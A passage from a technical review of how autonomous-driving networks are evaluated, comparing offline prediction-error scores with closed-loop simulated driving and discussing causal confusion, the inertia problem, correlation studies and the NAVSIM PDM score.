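Defenders of these tools can reply that the tools are meant to find bugs quickly, and that nobody expects them to certify a car as safe. Pei and colleagues did need only about half a second on a laptop to find the first image on which their driving networks disagreed, far less than a simulated drive takes.

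There is also good evidence that training on altered images improves networks. Tian and colleagues retrained a contest entry called Epoch with foggy and rainy images, and its reported MSE on other foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10. The Munich group retrained their steering network with one randomly altered copy of each training image added, then tested it on the road. The original network finished 1 of 12 drives with a wet road, mud on the windscreen, sun glare or raindrops, while the retrained one finished all 12.

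That result supports using altered images for training more than it supports consistency checks. The group chose the alterations at random and used the human driver's steering as labels. No check selected the images, so the experiment does not show that images that fail a check are more useful than others. Pei and colleagues retrained networks on images their tool had found, using the majority's answer as the label, but those networks classified handwritten digits. If driving networks shared an error, the majority's answer would contain it.

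A test that finds bugs should also help developers decide which ones to deal with first. The offline score would have helped with the camera network in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, where the 18 alterations with an average MSE of at least 0.2 included 13 of the 15 that caused a failure at the highest severity. A team with time to test only 18 alterations could have found most of the failures by testing those. However, this cutoff comes from looking at the results afterwards and might work less well on another car. The offline score would have been little help in setting priorities for the LiDAR system.

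A team also can't rely on someone else's list of dangerous alterations, because an alteration's effect can depend on the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained the same type of network in two simulators and applied the same artificial snow in both. With the snow, the car finished 30% of its drives in the first simulator and 96% in the second. With changes in contrast, it finished 90% in the first and 52% in the second.

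The defence is weakest where the papers claim to have found more than bugs. Tian and colleagues write that many of the errors they found could lead to fatal crashes, and Pei and colleagues describe cars hitting guardrails. Testing these claims about driving would have required a closed loop. A team can still start from such images, apply the same alteration throughout repeated runs of a simulated drive, and record whether the car stays on the road.

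## Low prediction error learned from the car's own past motion

A network can do well in an offline test without learning much about the road. Drivers change their steering and speed gradually, so their recent actions predict their next ones well. Many networks receive the car's speed or recent path as an input, or can infer it from a series of images. This history comes from the human driver in recorded frames, but from the network's own driving in a closed-loop test.

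Suppose a driver entering a bend steadily turns the steering from 0° to 10° over two seconds. At 20 frames per second, the angle changes by 0.25° per frame. A program that repeats the previous frame's angle is never off by more than 0.25°, a tenth of the limit that Ul Haq and colleagues used. But when the program drives, the previous angle is one it set itself, so a car that starts out straight keeps going straight and leaves the road at the first bend. This happens even if its errors don't compound, because the program has no way to respond to the bend.

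### The brake light

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two imagined networks that learn to brake from recordings of a human driver. One receives a view of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, so it doesn't start braking on the road, because the light comes on only after the network brakes.

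If the light is on in exactly the frames where a pedestrian is in the way, the rules "brake for the pedestrian" and "brake for the light" give the same output on every frame, so any score calculated from those outputs is the same for both.

The wrong rule can have a lower prediction error because a light is easier to detect than a pedestrian. Suppose a stop lasts three seconds, or 60 frames, and the light is missing only from the first frame. A network that follows the light is wrong on 1.7% of these frames. A network that relies on detecting the pedestrian but fails to do so in 5% of frames is wrong about three times as often, although only this network would ever start to brake.

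De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave one version the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, it was a symbol drawn on the screen. All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the score in play.

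For driving, the group cited results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which describes two versions of a network trained to drive in the video game GTA V, one of which also received the car's past positions. Perplexity is lower when a network assigns higher probability to the driver's recorded actions.

| Inputs | Perplexity on held-out recordings | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
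|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead view and past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Overhead view only | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the driver better but did worse on all three driving measures. The collision counts have wide margins (±5.72 and ±2.55), so they would not be convincing without the other measures.

Past motion is useful information because a driver needs to know the car's speed to decide how hard to brake. But recordings alone don't show how much of the link between past and present actions reflects a real reason to act. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for cases where a network relies on the previous action.

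De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy that requires running the network or questioning the expert, so recordings alone are not enough. They trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then let it act with different subsets and favoured those that earned the most reward. On the two control tasks, this found the right inputs within tens of attempts. They also tried asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions. This worked on the control tasks but not in the Atari games. They had added the misleading inputs deliberately, so the results do not show that the remedy would work on a real car.

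### Cars that stay stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) reports a similar failure in the CARLA simulator, which it calls the inertia problem. The network received a camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed, which it needed to accelerate and brake at the right times. But a car standing still in one recorded frame is almost always still in the next, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. It stopped too often and had trouble starting again.

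Failing to start moving after a stop barely raises a network's offline error. If a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recording has 10 frames per second, a network that always outputs "stay still" is right about 300 times before its first mistake. In the closed loop, the network keeps making that mistake, because the car doesn't move, its speed remains zero, and the next decision is the same.

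The group counted a drive as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose as training data increased from 2 to 100 hours. More hours of ordinary driving contain more waiting, but the variety of situations doesn't grow as fast. In most conditions, the networks trained on 10 hours drove best.

To reduce the problem, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network's image-processing part to estimate the car's speed. This pushes it to pick up visual cues related to speed, such as traffic lights and free space ahead, so that the network relies less on the speed input. The table shows the share of drives that reached their goal in time and without a collision, in a town and weather absent from the training data.

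| Traffic | Without speed estimation | With speed estimation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 54% | 56% |
| Dense | 13% | 24% |

The gain is large on empty roads and negligible in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart, and the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer inertia failures.

### Planners that barely used the road

By 2023, researchers were comparing most camera-based planners on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives. They usually scored planners offline by L2 error, the distance in metres between the car's planned and recorded positions. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a simple network that relied mainly on the car's own speed and past motion. It performed about as well as planners built around perception, with an average L2 error about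 20% lower.

Much of the L2 error depends on how accurately the planner estimates the car's current motion. If its speed estimate is off by 1 m/s, its predicted position is off by 3 m after three seconds, however well it interprets the scene. If it starts from the correct speed and assumes that speed stays constant, its prediction is only 2.25 m off after three seconds when the driver accelerates at 0.5 m/s².

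Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, traced the problem partly to the data. Driving in nuScenes is relatively simple, so planners that receive the car's speed make little use of the camera images. The group also argued that the two standard metrics, L2 error and collision rate, do not cover everything that makes a plan good. A path can be close to the human's and still cross the kerb, so they added a measure of whether the planned path stays on the road.

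Published scores were not always comparable either. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) notes that the code for the planners ST-P3 and VAD calculated both L2 error and collision rate differently from the code for UniAD.

The two nuScenes studies show that a low L2 error on nuScenes was no evidence that a planner understood the road. They don't prove that the camera-based planners ignored it, because a planner that understood the road perfectly could have the same L2 error as one that didn't, provided the driver did nothing surprising.

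The weakness also appears in KITScenes, a newer German dataset. *AutoE2E* (2026), from the Autoware Foundation's robotaxi working group, compares planners on 202 moments from that dataset. The table shows the average distance from the recorded path over the next one and three seconds, both for the planners and for a rule that continues at the current velocity.

| Planner | Over 1 s | Over 3 s |
|---|---|---|
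| Constant velocity | 0.168 m | 1.162 m |
| AutoE2E, trained further on KITScenes | 0.147 m | 0.744 m |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | 0.173 m | 0.764 m |
| AutoE2E, original version | 0.176 m | 0.854 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.187 m | 1.124 m |
| METEOR | 0.219 m | 1.240 m |

Over one second, the constant-velocity rule beat all but one of the listed networks. Over three seconds, it still beat METEOR and came close to Alpamayo 1.5, while the other three clearly beat it. The networks had different cameras and training, so the table does not rank them fairly, but it does show that a small error over a short distance proves little.

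### The reverse case on nuPlan

A planner can also drive well while predicting the human driver's trajectory badly. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, which offers both recorded drives and a closed-loop simulator. A simple rule-based planner did well in the closed loop and poorly on offline trajectory error, while learned planners did the reverse.

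Safe driving need not match one person's driving, as was also the case with the false alarms on Stocco and colleagues' model car. Sensible rules about lanes and distances don't require a planner to copy how quickly a driver pulled away from a junction, so a planner that follows them can be metres from the recorded position and still be safe. An offline threshold strict enough to reject this planner could still pass a learned planner that drives worse.

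That comparison covered planners from 2023, and learned planners have since improved in closed-loop tests. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that continue training a network after it has learned to imitate recordings. The highest driving score it lists on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, is 89.72 out of 100, achieved by TakeVLA, which learned from moments when a human had to take over. At those moments, unlike in ordinary recordings, the car's recent motion is the wrong guide to what it should do next.

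### Explanations since 2023

Causal confusion is now one of several explanations for the gap between offline and closed-loop results. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) adds that a planned path can be close to the recorded one but hard for the car's controller to follow.

The broadest recent analysis is by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, who ran planners trained on recorded data in a common closed-loop simulator. They distinguish two causes:

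- **Observation shift.** The simulator's images look different from the training images, so the network misreads the scene.
- **Objective mismatch.** Training rewards a planner for a whole path that fits a fixed recording. In the closed loop, the car follows only the start of each path before planning again, and other road users may react.

The group isolated observation shift by keeping the car on the recorded path and changing only the style of the images. Prediction errors rose sharply. Adding a network to translate the planner's internal features from one style to the other recovered much of the lost accuracy. The group therefore considers objective mismatch the main problem.

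Zhao and colleagues' evidence comes from planners that propose several paths and rank them with a learned score. They compared driving by that ranking with driving by the simulator's own measure of path quality. The gap between the two widened once simulations ran beyond the four seconds that the planners plan ahead. The correlation between offline and closed-loop scores also fell as simulations got longer, though it was based on only about five planners.

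One comparison shows an offline gain reversing. DiffusionDriveV2 is a version of the planner DiffusionDrive with extra training to raise an offline reward. It scores higher than the original on the offline benchmark NAVSIM. In *BridgeSim*, with traffic that reacted to the car, its driving score was 31.9, against 45.3 for the original. (This score multiplies the share of the route completed by an average rating for safety and driving quality.)

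The group then adapted the planners without retraining them. They corrected the image features, chose among the proposed paths with a new score, and kept the previous path unless a new one scored higher. DiffusionDriveV2 rose to 54.0 and DiffusionDrive to 62.7. This suggests the planners had often proposed better paths than the ones they chose. But the new score used much the same criteria as the driving score, and it relied on an accurate map and the speeds of other road users, so some improvement was to be expected.

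Yang and colleagues cite this analysis and recommend treating offline scores as auxiliary evidence. However, the analysis doesn't test whether networks copy past motion, which remains a problem. The original version of AutoE2E, which receives 6.4 seconds of the car's own past motion, drove five simulated scenes. It hit nothing, but in four scenes it left the road 2.5 to 4.1 seconds after taking control.

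The developers traced this to one input, the history of the car's yaw rate (how fast it had been turning). When the history contained a slight turn, the network planned more turning, and the car drifted further. When they replayed recorded inputs with that history set to zero, the planned path stayed within about 2° of straight, even at points where the car had drifted 5–10° in the live run. They had not yet repeated the closed-loop drives with the history removed, so the explanation is well supported but not confirmed.

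### What a consistency check would find

The program that repeats the previous steering angle never uses the image, so it passes any check that alters only the image. It also passes the offline test, unlike a network that always outputs zero, which passes the same image checks but has high prediction error on bends.

Altering the motion history instead of the image would immediately reveal a network's reliance on past motion. *AutoE2E*'s replay with the yaw-rate history set to zero was such a check and needed no labels. But the developers ran it after the closed-loop failures, when they already had a reason to look at that input.

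Such a check is easy to interpret only if the altered input should have no effect. If a tester switches on the dashboard light in the image, any change in braking is an error, because the light is never a reason to brake. But a car that is already turning may need different steering from one that is not, so changing the speed or yaw rate input may rightly change the output. A changed output then shows that the network uses the input, but not that it uses it wrongly.

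A tester could check for the inertia problem without driving by taking a frame in which the light has just turned green and the road is clear, then setting the speed input first to zero and then to a slow crawl. The network should press the throttle in both cases. If it does so only when the car is already rolling, it has the fault. Recordings contain few such frames compared with the long waits before them, so an average over all frames could hide the fault.

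Another useful test is to change the input in a way that should change the steering. For example, a tester could pair images of a bend with the motion history from a straight road. A network that still steers straight is ignoring the bend. The tester only needs to know that the steering should change, not the exact angle.

Comparing networks cannot reveal a shortcut they all share, so testers need at least one network trained without the car's past motion as input. That network may still agree with the others on ordinary recorded frames, where the shortcut works. De Haan and colleagues looked for disagreements in situations their networks had reached by acting on their own.

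A network that passes all these checks may still rely on a cue nobody thought to alter. For example, even with the dashboard covered, the camera tilts down when the driver brakes because the nose of the car dips.

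## Ranking driving models by their prediction error

A team developing a driving network usually has to choose among several versions. An offline score can guide that choice if it ranks the versions correctly, even if it doesn't predict how often each would crash. Studies disagree on how well offline scores do this. The scores ranked networks most accurately when the networks differed only in scale, and least accurately when they differed in design.

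### Forty-five networks in two towns

Codevilla and colleagues carried out the first systematic study in 2018. They trained 45 networks to steer through a simulated town in CARLA, following commands such as "left" or "straight" at junctions. The networks differed in the amount (0.2 to 80 hours) and kind of training data, the number of layers, the loss function, and the measures against overfitting. The networks controlled only the steering, while the program that had driven the car to collect the training data controlled the throttle and brake.

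All the training data came from Town 1. The group tested the networks there and in Town 2, which was new to them, in weather that was also new. The main closed-loop measure was the success rate, the share of 25 trips through traffic that the car completed. The group tested each network at 11 points during training, so many of the results come from earlier and later versions of the same network.

In Town 2, the Pearson correlation between MSE and success rate was −0.39, where −1 would mean that success fell in a straight line as error rose. Differences in MSE therefore accounted for only about 15% of the variation in success.

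Two networks had similar prediction accuracy, but one crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. Their steering on the recorded frames looked much alike, apart from one large error in a bend by the network that crashed.

The correlation of 0.39 partly reflects how the group calculated it. To concentrate on the better networks, they first removed the half of the results with the largest offline errors. This is sensible for a team choosing between good candidates, but narrowing the range of errors usually lowers a correlation. Chance also lowers it, because a success rate measured over 25 trips can easily be 10 percentage points off, so even a perfect offline score would not reach a correlation of 1.

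### Alternatives to squared error

The group tried five other scores on the same kind of frames. In the table, a is the label, â is the network's output, and v is the car's speed.

| Score | Calculation | Idea behind it | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | Average of \|a − â\| | Rare large errors should count for less than in the MSE | 0.61 |
| Speed-weighted error | Average of \|a − â\| × v | Errors matter more at high speed | No gain over absolute error |
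| Accumulated error | Sum (a − â) × v over the next T frames, then average the size of the sum | Errors in one direction add up, while oscillations cancel | No gain over absolute error |
| Quantized error | Share of frames where a and â fall into different classes (left, straight or right) | Only the general direction matters | 0.65 |
| Thresholded relative error | Share of frames where \|a − â\| is at least α × \|a\| | A given error matters less in a sharp turn | 0.64 |

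The quantized error counts an angle as left or right only if it exceeds a threshold σ. Each correlation leaves out the worst half of the networks by its own score, so the correlations do not all cover the same networks.

The accumulated error surprisingly did not help, even though it came closest to the theory of how a car drifts. The simple car model suggests two reasons. Summing speed times steering error gives only the heading error, and getting the sideways displacement takes a second sum. The more basic reason is that all the errors come from frames on the reference path, so no sum of them includes how the network steers once the car has drifted.

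To imitate the choice a developer faces, Codevilla and colleagues also varied one training decision at a time and checked whether the network with the lowest offline error drove best. With six decisions and two towns, there were 12 comparisons. The network with the lowest thresholded error (α = 0.1) drove best in 10 of them, and the network with the lowest MSE drove best in 6.

This whole advantage came from Town 1, where the thresholded error was right six times and the MSE twice. In the unfamiliar town, both were right four times out of six. Some of these comparisons were also very close. In one, the best model completed two of its 25 trips and the next-best models completed one each.

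### Why side-facing cameras helped

Changing the frames raised the correlation between error and success more than changing the formula did. When the group calculated the MSE on recordings in which random disturbances had pushed the car off course, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.54. It rose to 0.77 with frames from three cameras, one facing forward and the others turned 30° to the left and right.

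A camera turned 30° to the left shows roughly what the forward camera would show if the whole car pointed that way, so the correct response is to steer back to the right. Side views therefore test whether a model can recover from a wrong heading, which forward views from a well-driven car barely test.

Suppose two networks both output a steering angle of 0.5° when the car points straight ahead. One steers back by 0.5° for each degree that the car points off course, and the other by only 0.1°. Their errors are identical on forward-facing frames. On a view turned 30° to the left, the first steers about 15° to the right and the second about 3°, a difference that would show up under any error formula.

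Differences in training are unlikely to explain the result. Only some of the 45 networks had trained on side views, so the error on side views might have separated those networks from the rest, but the group found that training with one camera or three made surprisingly little difference to driving.

A 30° turn is much larger than the deviations a car should reach in ordinary lane keeping. A network could respond well to a view that far off and hardly react when the car points 2° off course. The side cameras also turn the view without moving it far sideways, so they test how well the network corrects its heading more than how well it corrects its position. Recordings with disturbances contain both kinds of correction, though most of their frames may show a car close to its proper path.

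### Eighty-two variants on harder routes

Aich and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with networks that controlled speed as well as steering. They used 82 variants of TransFuser, a network that combines camera and LiDAR data and outputs waypoints. The variants differed in their image-processing part, in whether they used LiDAR, and in how long they had trained. The group also applied dropout to some variants during testing, switching off a random 10–30% of the network's units to widen the range of driving quality.

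Each variant drove 36 routes in CARLA, averaging 1.5 km, and the main closed-loop measure was the driving score. The two error measures that did best in 2018 were much less predictive here. The thresholded error had a correlation of 0.56 with the driving score, and the quantized error had a correlation of only 0.22. Even the distance between the last predicted waypoint and the last recorded one, a standard measure for planners, correlated more strongly with the driving score than either of them.

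Aich and colleagues think the older scores looked good because the 2018 test was so simple. That is plausible, since both scores measure only steering, and these cars could also fail by braking too late. The quantized error may also have done worse because of its threshold. The group set σ at 0.5, which they describe as the midpoint of the steering range, so any gentler turn counted as driving straight. A network that completely missed a moderate bend would have had no error there.

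### Weighting errors by uncertainty

Aich and colleagues proposed a score that gives more weight to frames on which the network is unsure. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Run the network K times on the same frame, each time with a different random set of units switched off.
2. Calculate the variance u of the K outputs. A large variance suggests that the training data did not prepare the network well for this frame.
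3. Multiply the prediction error on that frame by u raised to a power γ, which controls how strongly uncertainty counts.
4. Average the result over all N frames. Do this for several error formulas, and add the averages together with weights β.

In symbols, with Lₜ(i) for the error on frame i under formula t,

uncertainty-weighted error = Σₜ βₜ × (1/N) Σᵢ uᵢ^γ Lₜ(i)

Suppose nine out of ten frames show an easy road, where the variance is 0.1, and the tenth shows a junction, where it is 4. One network makes a single 5° error on the easy road, and another makes a single 5° error at the junction. Both have an MAE of 0.5°. If the absolute errors are weighted by the variance with γ = 1, the weighted error is 0.05 for the first network and 2 for the second.

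The new score had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier score. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the group used the variance of several networks' outputs instead of dropout.

The first two steps amount to a consistency check. Its known weakness is that a network that always steers straight ahead gets the best possible score, a weighted error of zero, because its steering never varies.

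The group's follow-up test, which applied the uncertainties from a single network to all the variants, suggests a remedy. The correlation was 0.67 with a network trained for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and 0.73 with one trained for 40. With this change, a network that always steers straight would get a bad score if it made large errors on the difficult frames. The score apparently doesn't depend on each network's own uncertainties, and may work mainly by picking out frames that are difficult for all of them.

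Switching off units while a variant drives probably makes it drive worse and makes its outputs more variable, so the original score might have partly measured how much dropout the group had applied. This test also avoids that problem, because the fixed uncertainties are the same for every variant.

### Were the weights fitted to the same models?

The paper calls the weights β "optimized" but describes no separate set of models for testing them. If the group chose the weights that gave the highest correlation across these 82 variants, the 0.69 correlation partly reflects fitting to those variants, and the score would probably do somewhat worse on new networks. The follow-up test doesn't rule this out, because it fixed the uncertainties but not β.

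The effect may be small, since the group found that combining uncertainty with the two basic errors, MAE and MSE, was enough. But the lead over the best earlier score is also small. If the 82 variants were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.69 would run from about 0.56 to 0.79. The actual interval should be wider, because many variants are the same network at different stages of training or with different amounts of dropout. A fairer test would choose β on some network designs and measure the correlation on others.

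The group's tests with small vehicles avoid the problem of β because they used a single error, the uncertainty-weighted MAE of steering and throttle combined. In the first setting, a small robot drove indoors on a level floor under steady light, past traffic lights and moving toys. The weighted error had the highest correlation with all five closed-loop measures the group examined.

In the second setting, a large radio-controlled car drove longer routes on an uneven pedestrian walkway, with five turns and three people crossing. The weighted error was again the best predictor of success rate, but the unweighted error predicted the driving score better. The group attributes this to the offline and driving conditions differing more outdoors. If so, the method is weakest when conditions change between the recording and the drive, which is when a team would most want a warning. These results support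 weighting by uncertainty in general, but they don't test the combined score that reached 0.69.

### Offline loss and driving at Waymo

The best evidence in favour of offline scores comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of one design, with 900,000 to 118 million weights, on about 447,000 hours of human driving. The models receive the positions of road users, a map and the state of traffic lights, and predict how the road users will move. The researchers used logarithmic loss to measure the models' offline error.

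The loss fell steadily as training compute grew. The group then briefly fine-tuned models of different sizes to plan for one car along a route, and tested them in 30-second driving simulations. The number of failed scenarios fell in much the same way as the loss. The group concluded that offline performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

The definition of failure makes this result less surprising. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or covered much more or much less distance than the human driver had. The distance conditions measure how closely the model imitates the human, which the offline loss also measures. Because the failure count combines all three conditions, we can't tell from it how much of the improvement was safer driving.

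Producing the ranking also required some closed-loop testing. Before counting failures, the group used the same set of simulated scenarios to adjust how assertively each model drove. The adjustment was meant to make the models equally likely to get too far or not far enough, not to reduce failures directly. But a team with only the offline losses could not have made it, and the models might have ranked differently without it.

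### When more data stopped helping

Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) got a different result when comparing models of a single design. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, they trained camera-based planners on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. The offline error kept falling up to the largest dataset. Between 4,096 and 8,192 hours, for example, the average error at the end of a three-second path fell from 0.936 m to 0.912 m. In simulation, however, the average distance driven before the car left the road stopped improving beyond 256 hours of training data, at around 1 km.

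The simulation covered only two highway scenarios with little traffic, so the plateau may not occur in other conditions. The networks also trained on real video but drove on simulated images. The group altered the training images to reduce this difference and enlarged the planning part of the network, but neither change removed the plateau. The group attributes the plateau partly to distribution shift. Waymo's models receive positions and maps instead of images, which may be one reason their driving kept improving.

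*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that offline error followed a regular curve as data grew, but the closed-loop measure did not follow the same curve. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Jeon, Kim and colleagues trained a network to imitate human drivers. Its simulated driving improved with more data, then leveled off after about 20,000 scenes.

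### Within one family and across families

Baniodeh and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared models that differed in design, size and training objective, whereas theirs changed only the scale. This could matter because, in the simple car model, a bias of b degrees and a correction of k degrees per metre leave the car b/k metres from the lane centre, but the offline error measures only b.

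Suppose the networks in family A learned from recordings with many recoveries and have k = 1, while those in family B learned from recordings with few and have k = 0.25. In both families, more data reduces the bias but does not change k.

| Training data | Family A: offline error | Family A: distance from centre | Family B: offline error | Family B: distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.90° | 0.9 m | 0.40° | 1.6 m |
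| 100 hours | 0.70° | 0.7 m | 0.35° | 1.4 m |
| 1,000 hours | 0.50° | 0.5 m | 0.30° | 1.2 m |

Within each family, networks with lower offline error always drive better. But every network in family B has a lower error than every network in family A and drives worse. Across all six networks, the rank correlation between error and distance from the centre is −0.54, and the network with the lowest error strays more than a metre from the centre.

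The 2018 results contain hints of both agreement and disagreement between MSE and driving success. When Codevilla and colleagues changed only the amount of training data, MSE and success in Town 2 ranked the networks in the same order, although no network completed more than two of its 25 trips. When they changed only the kind of data, the network with the lowest MSE completed one trip, while the most successful network, which was trained on recordings with disturbances, completed five.

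Comparisons between published planners resemble the table as a whole more than either family. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects results for seven planners, with offline error measured as the distance from the recorded path.

| Planner | Offline error | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.72 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.80 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.42 |
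| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.89 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.88 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.91 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.63 |

UniAD has the lowest error and the second-worst driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the correlation calculated from the figures in the table is −0.14. With only seven planners, neither value is clearly different from zero. Without TCP, which is worst on both measures, the correlation is +0.37, so planners with larger errors tended to drive better.

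The same pattern appears when a separate module predicts the movements of other road users. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) combined several such predictors with two planners and found that more accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving. In some cases, a smaller version of a predictor, with up to 86% fewer weights, did as well as the full version or better. Consistency between successive predictions also mattered, but the usual offline benchmarks don't measure it because they score only one prediction per scene.

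### Does the error add anything to the amount of data?

A correlation between offline error and driving performance within one family of networks may also be due to the amount of training data. More data usually lowers the error and improves the driving, so the two can correlate even if the error doesn't help predict which of two networks trained on the same amount of data drives better.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested whether offline error predicts how often a robot arm succeeds at picking up a ball. Cowling trained four types of network on 12 to 200 demonstrations and compared their offline errors with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm. Within each type, networks with lower errors succeeded more often, but the link was no stronger than the number of demonstrations alone would produce. Among networks of one type trained on the same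 demonstrations, the error did not predict which would succeed more often.

Across types, the ranking by error was almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by success rate. The type with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, mostly because the arm never left its resting position, much like the cars that stayed stopped at green lights. The comparison covered only five groups of networks, and their errors were measured over different lengths of movement. Even so, two types measured over the same length had nearly equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, but succeeded in 38% and 73% of attempts. Among attempts in which the arm moved, they succeeded in 71% and 73%.

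The Waymo study leaves open whether offline loss helps predict failures beyond what computing power already predicts, because both the loss and the number of failures improved with computing power. Comparing models of the same size, trained on the same data from different random starting points, would help answer this. If the model with the lower loss still drove better, a team could use the loss to choose between finished models as well as to confirm that more training had helped.

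## Scoring short simulated rollouts from recorded scenes

Prediction error counts every difference from the human driver's path, including harmless ones. Researchers have therefore built tests that simulate the next few seconds of a recorded scene, with the car following the network's planned path, and score the outcome. These are still offline tests, because all the network's inputs exist before the test begins. They rank planners better than prediction error does, but their agreement with closed-loop results depends heavily on how closely the closed-loop test resembles the short rollout.

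### Four seconds from one recorded moment

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this kind, and 143 teams entered a competition that used it that year. The network receives the recorded sensor data from one moment, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, straight or right. It returns a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation, which represents the scene from above as boxes on a map, then moves the car along this path in steps of a tenth of a second. The other road users repeat their recorded movements. The network cannot revise its path during the four seconds, so the simulation does not have to generate new camera images.

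The result is the PDM score, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

| Term | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision for which the car is at fault | 1; 0.5 after hitting a static object; 0 after hitting a road user |
| DAC | Staying on the drivable area | 1 or 0 |
| EP | Progress along the route, as a share of the most the car could safely have made | 0 to 1 |
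| TTC | Time to collision: whether the car would soon hit something if it kept its speed and heading | 1 if not, 0 if so |
| C | Comfort: whether acceleration and its rate of change stay within limits | 1 or 0 |

A planner's score is the average over all scenes, usually given as a percentage. The test needs a map and the positions of all road users, rather than the human's path as a label.

Most recorded driving is too easy to separate good planners from bad ones. On the full dataset, a rule that keeps the current speed and heading scored 79%, and human drivers scored 91%. The group removed scenes where this rule scored above 80%, and scenes where the human scored below 80%, which often indicates faulty annotations. On the remaining scenes, the rule scored 22% and the humans 95%.

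This filtering also made it harder to do well by copying past motion, as a simple network had done on nuScenes. On NAVSIM's 12,000 test scenes, a network that received only the car's speed, acceleration and command scored 65.6, while TransFuser, which also received camera and LiDAR data, scored 84.0.

### A distant plan that scores well and a close one that scores zero

Suppose a human driver overtakes a cyclist on a road with two lanes in the same direction. The driver leaves 80 cm of space and covers 40 m in four seconds. One network plans to move into the left lane and covers 36 m. It ends 3.5 m to the side of the human's position and 4 m behind it, or about 5.3 m away. If 40 m is the most the car could safely have covered, its progress is 0.9 and its score is

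1 × 1 × (5 × 0.9 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 0.96

A second network's plan stays within 90 cm of the human's position throughout, but it veers toward the cyclist and hits them. NC is therefore 0, which makes the whole score 0. Prediction error would rank this plan far ahead of the first.

The formula is much more lenient towards excessive caution. A plan that covers half the possible distance and is otherwise perfect scores 0.79. A waiting car that never sets off, although it could have travelled 20 m, still scores 7/12, or 0.58, if it loses no other points. In a closed-loop test, this car would complete none of its route and get a driving score of zero. The networks that failed to restart after a stop could therefore still score above 0.5 in NAVSIM.

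### Agreement with nuPlan's simulator

Dauner and colleagues compared the PDM score with closed-loop results in the nuPlan simulator for 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners. Both overall and within each of the five types of planner, the PDM score agreed with those results better than nuPlan's own offline score, which measures distance from the human driver's path. Agreement improved when the group shortened the closed-loop drives from 15 seconds to 4, and when planners updated their plans twice a second instead of ten times.

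The conditions of this comparison favoured the PDM score. The score reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score, so both tests reward nearly the same things. In the default setting, the other traffic replayed its recording in both tests. The planners received the exact positions of road users, so the comparison could not include failures in which a network misreads camera images from an unfamiliar position. Dauner and colleagues warn that a high PDM score does not always mean a high closed-loop score.

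The test has the advantage of giving the same score each time it is run on the same network, unless the network behaves randomly. Scores still vary by chance between training runs. Three copies of TransFuser, trained from different random starting points, scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4, so a difference of less than a point between two planners is weak evidence that one is better.

### Testing recovery with displaced views

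A NAVSIM rollout always starts where the human driver was, so it cannot show how a network recovers from a bad position. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second stage to test this.

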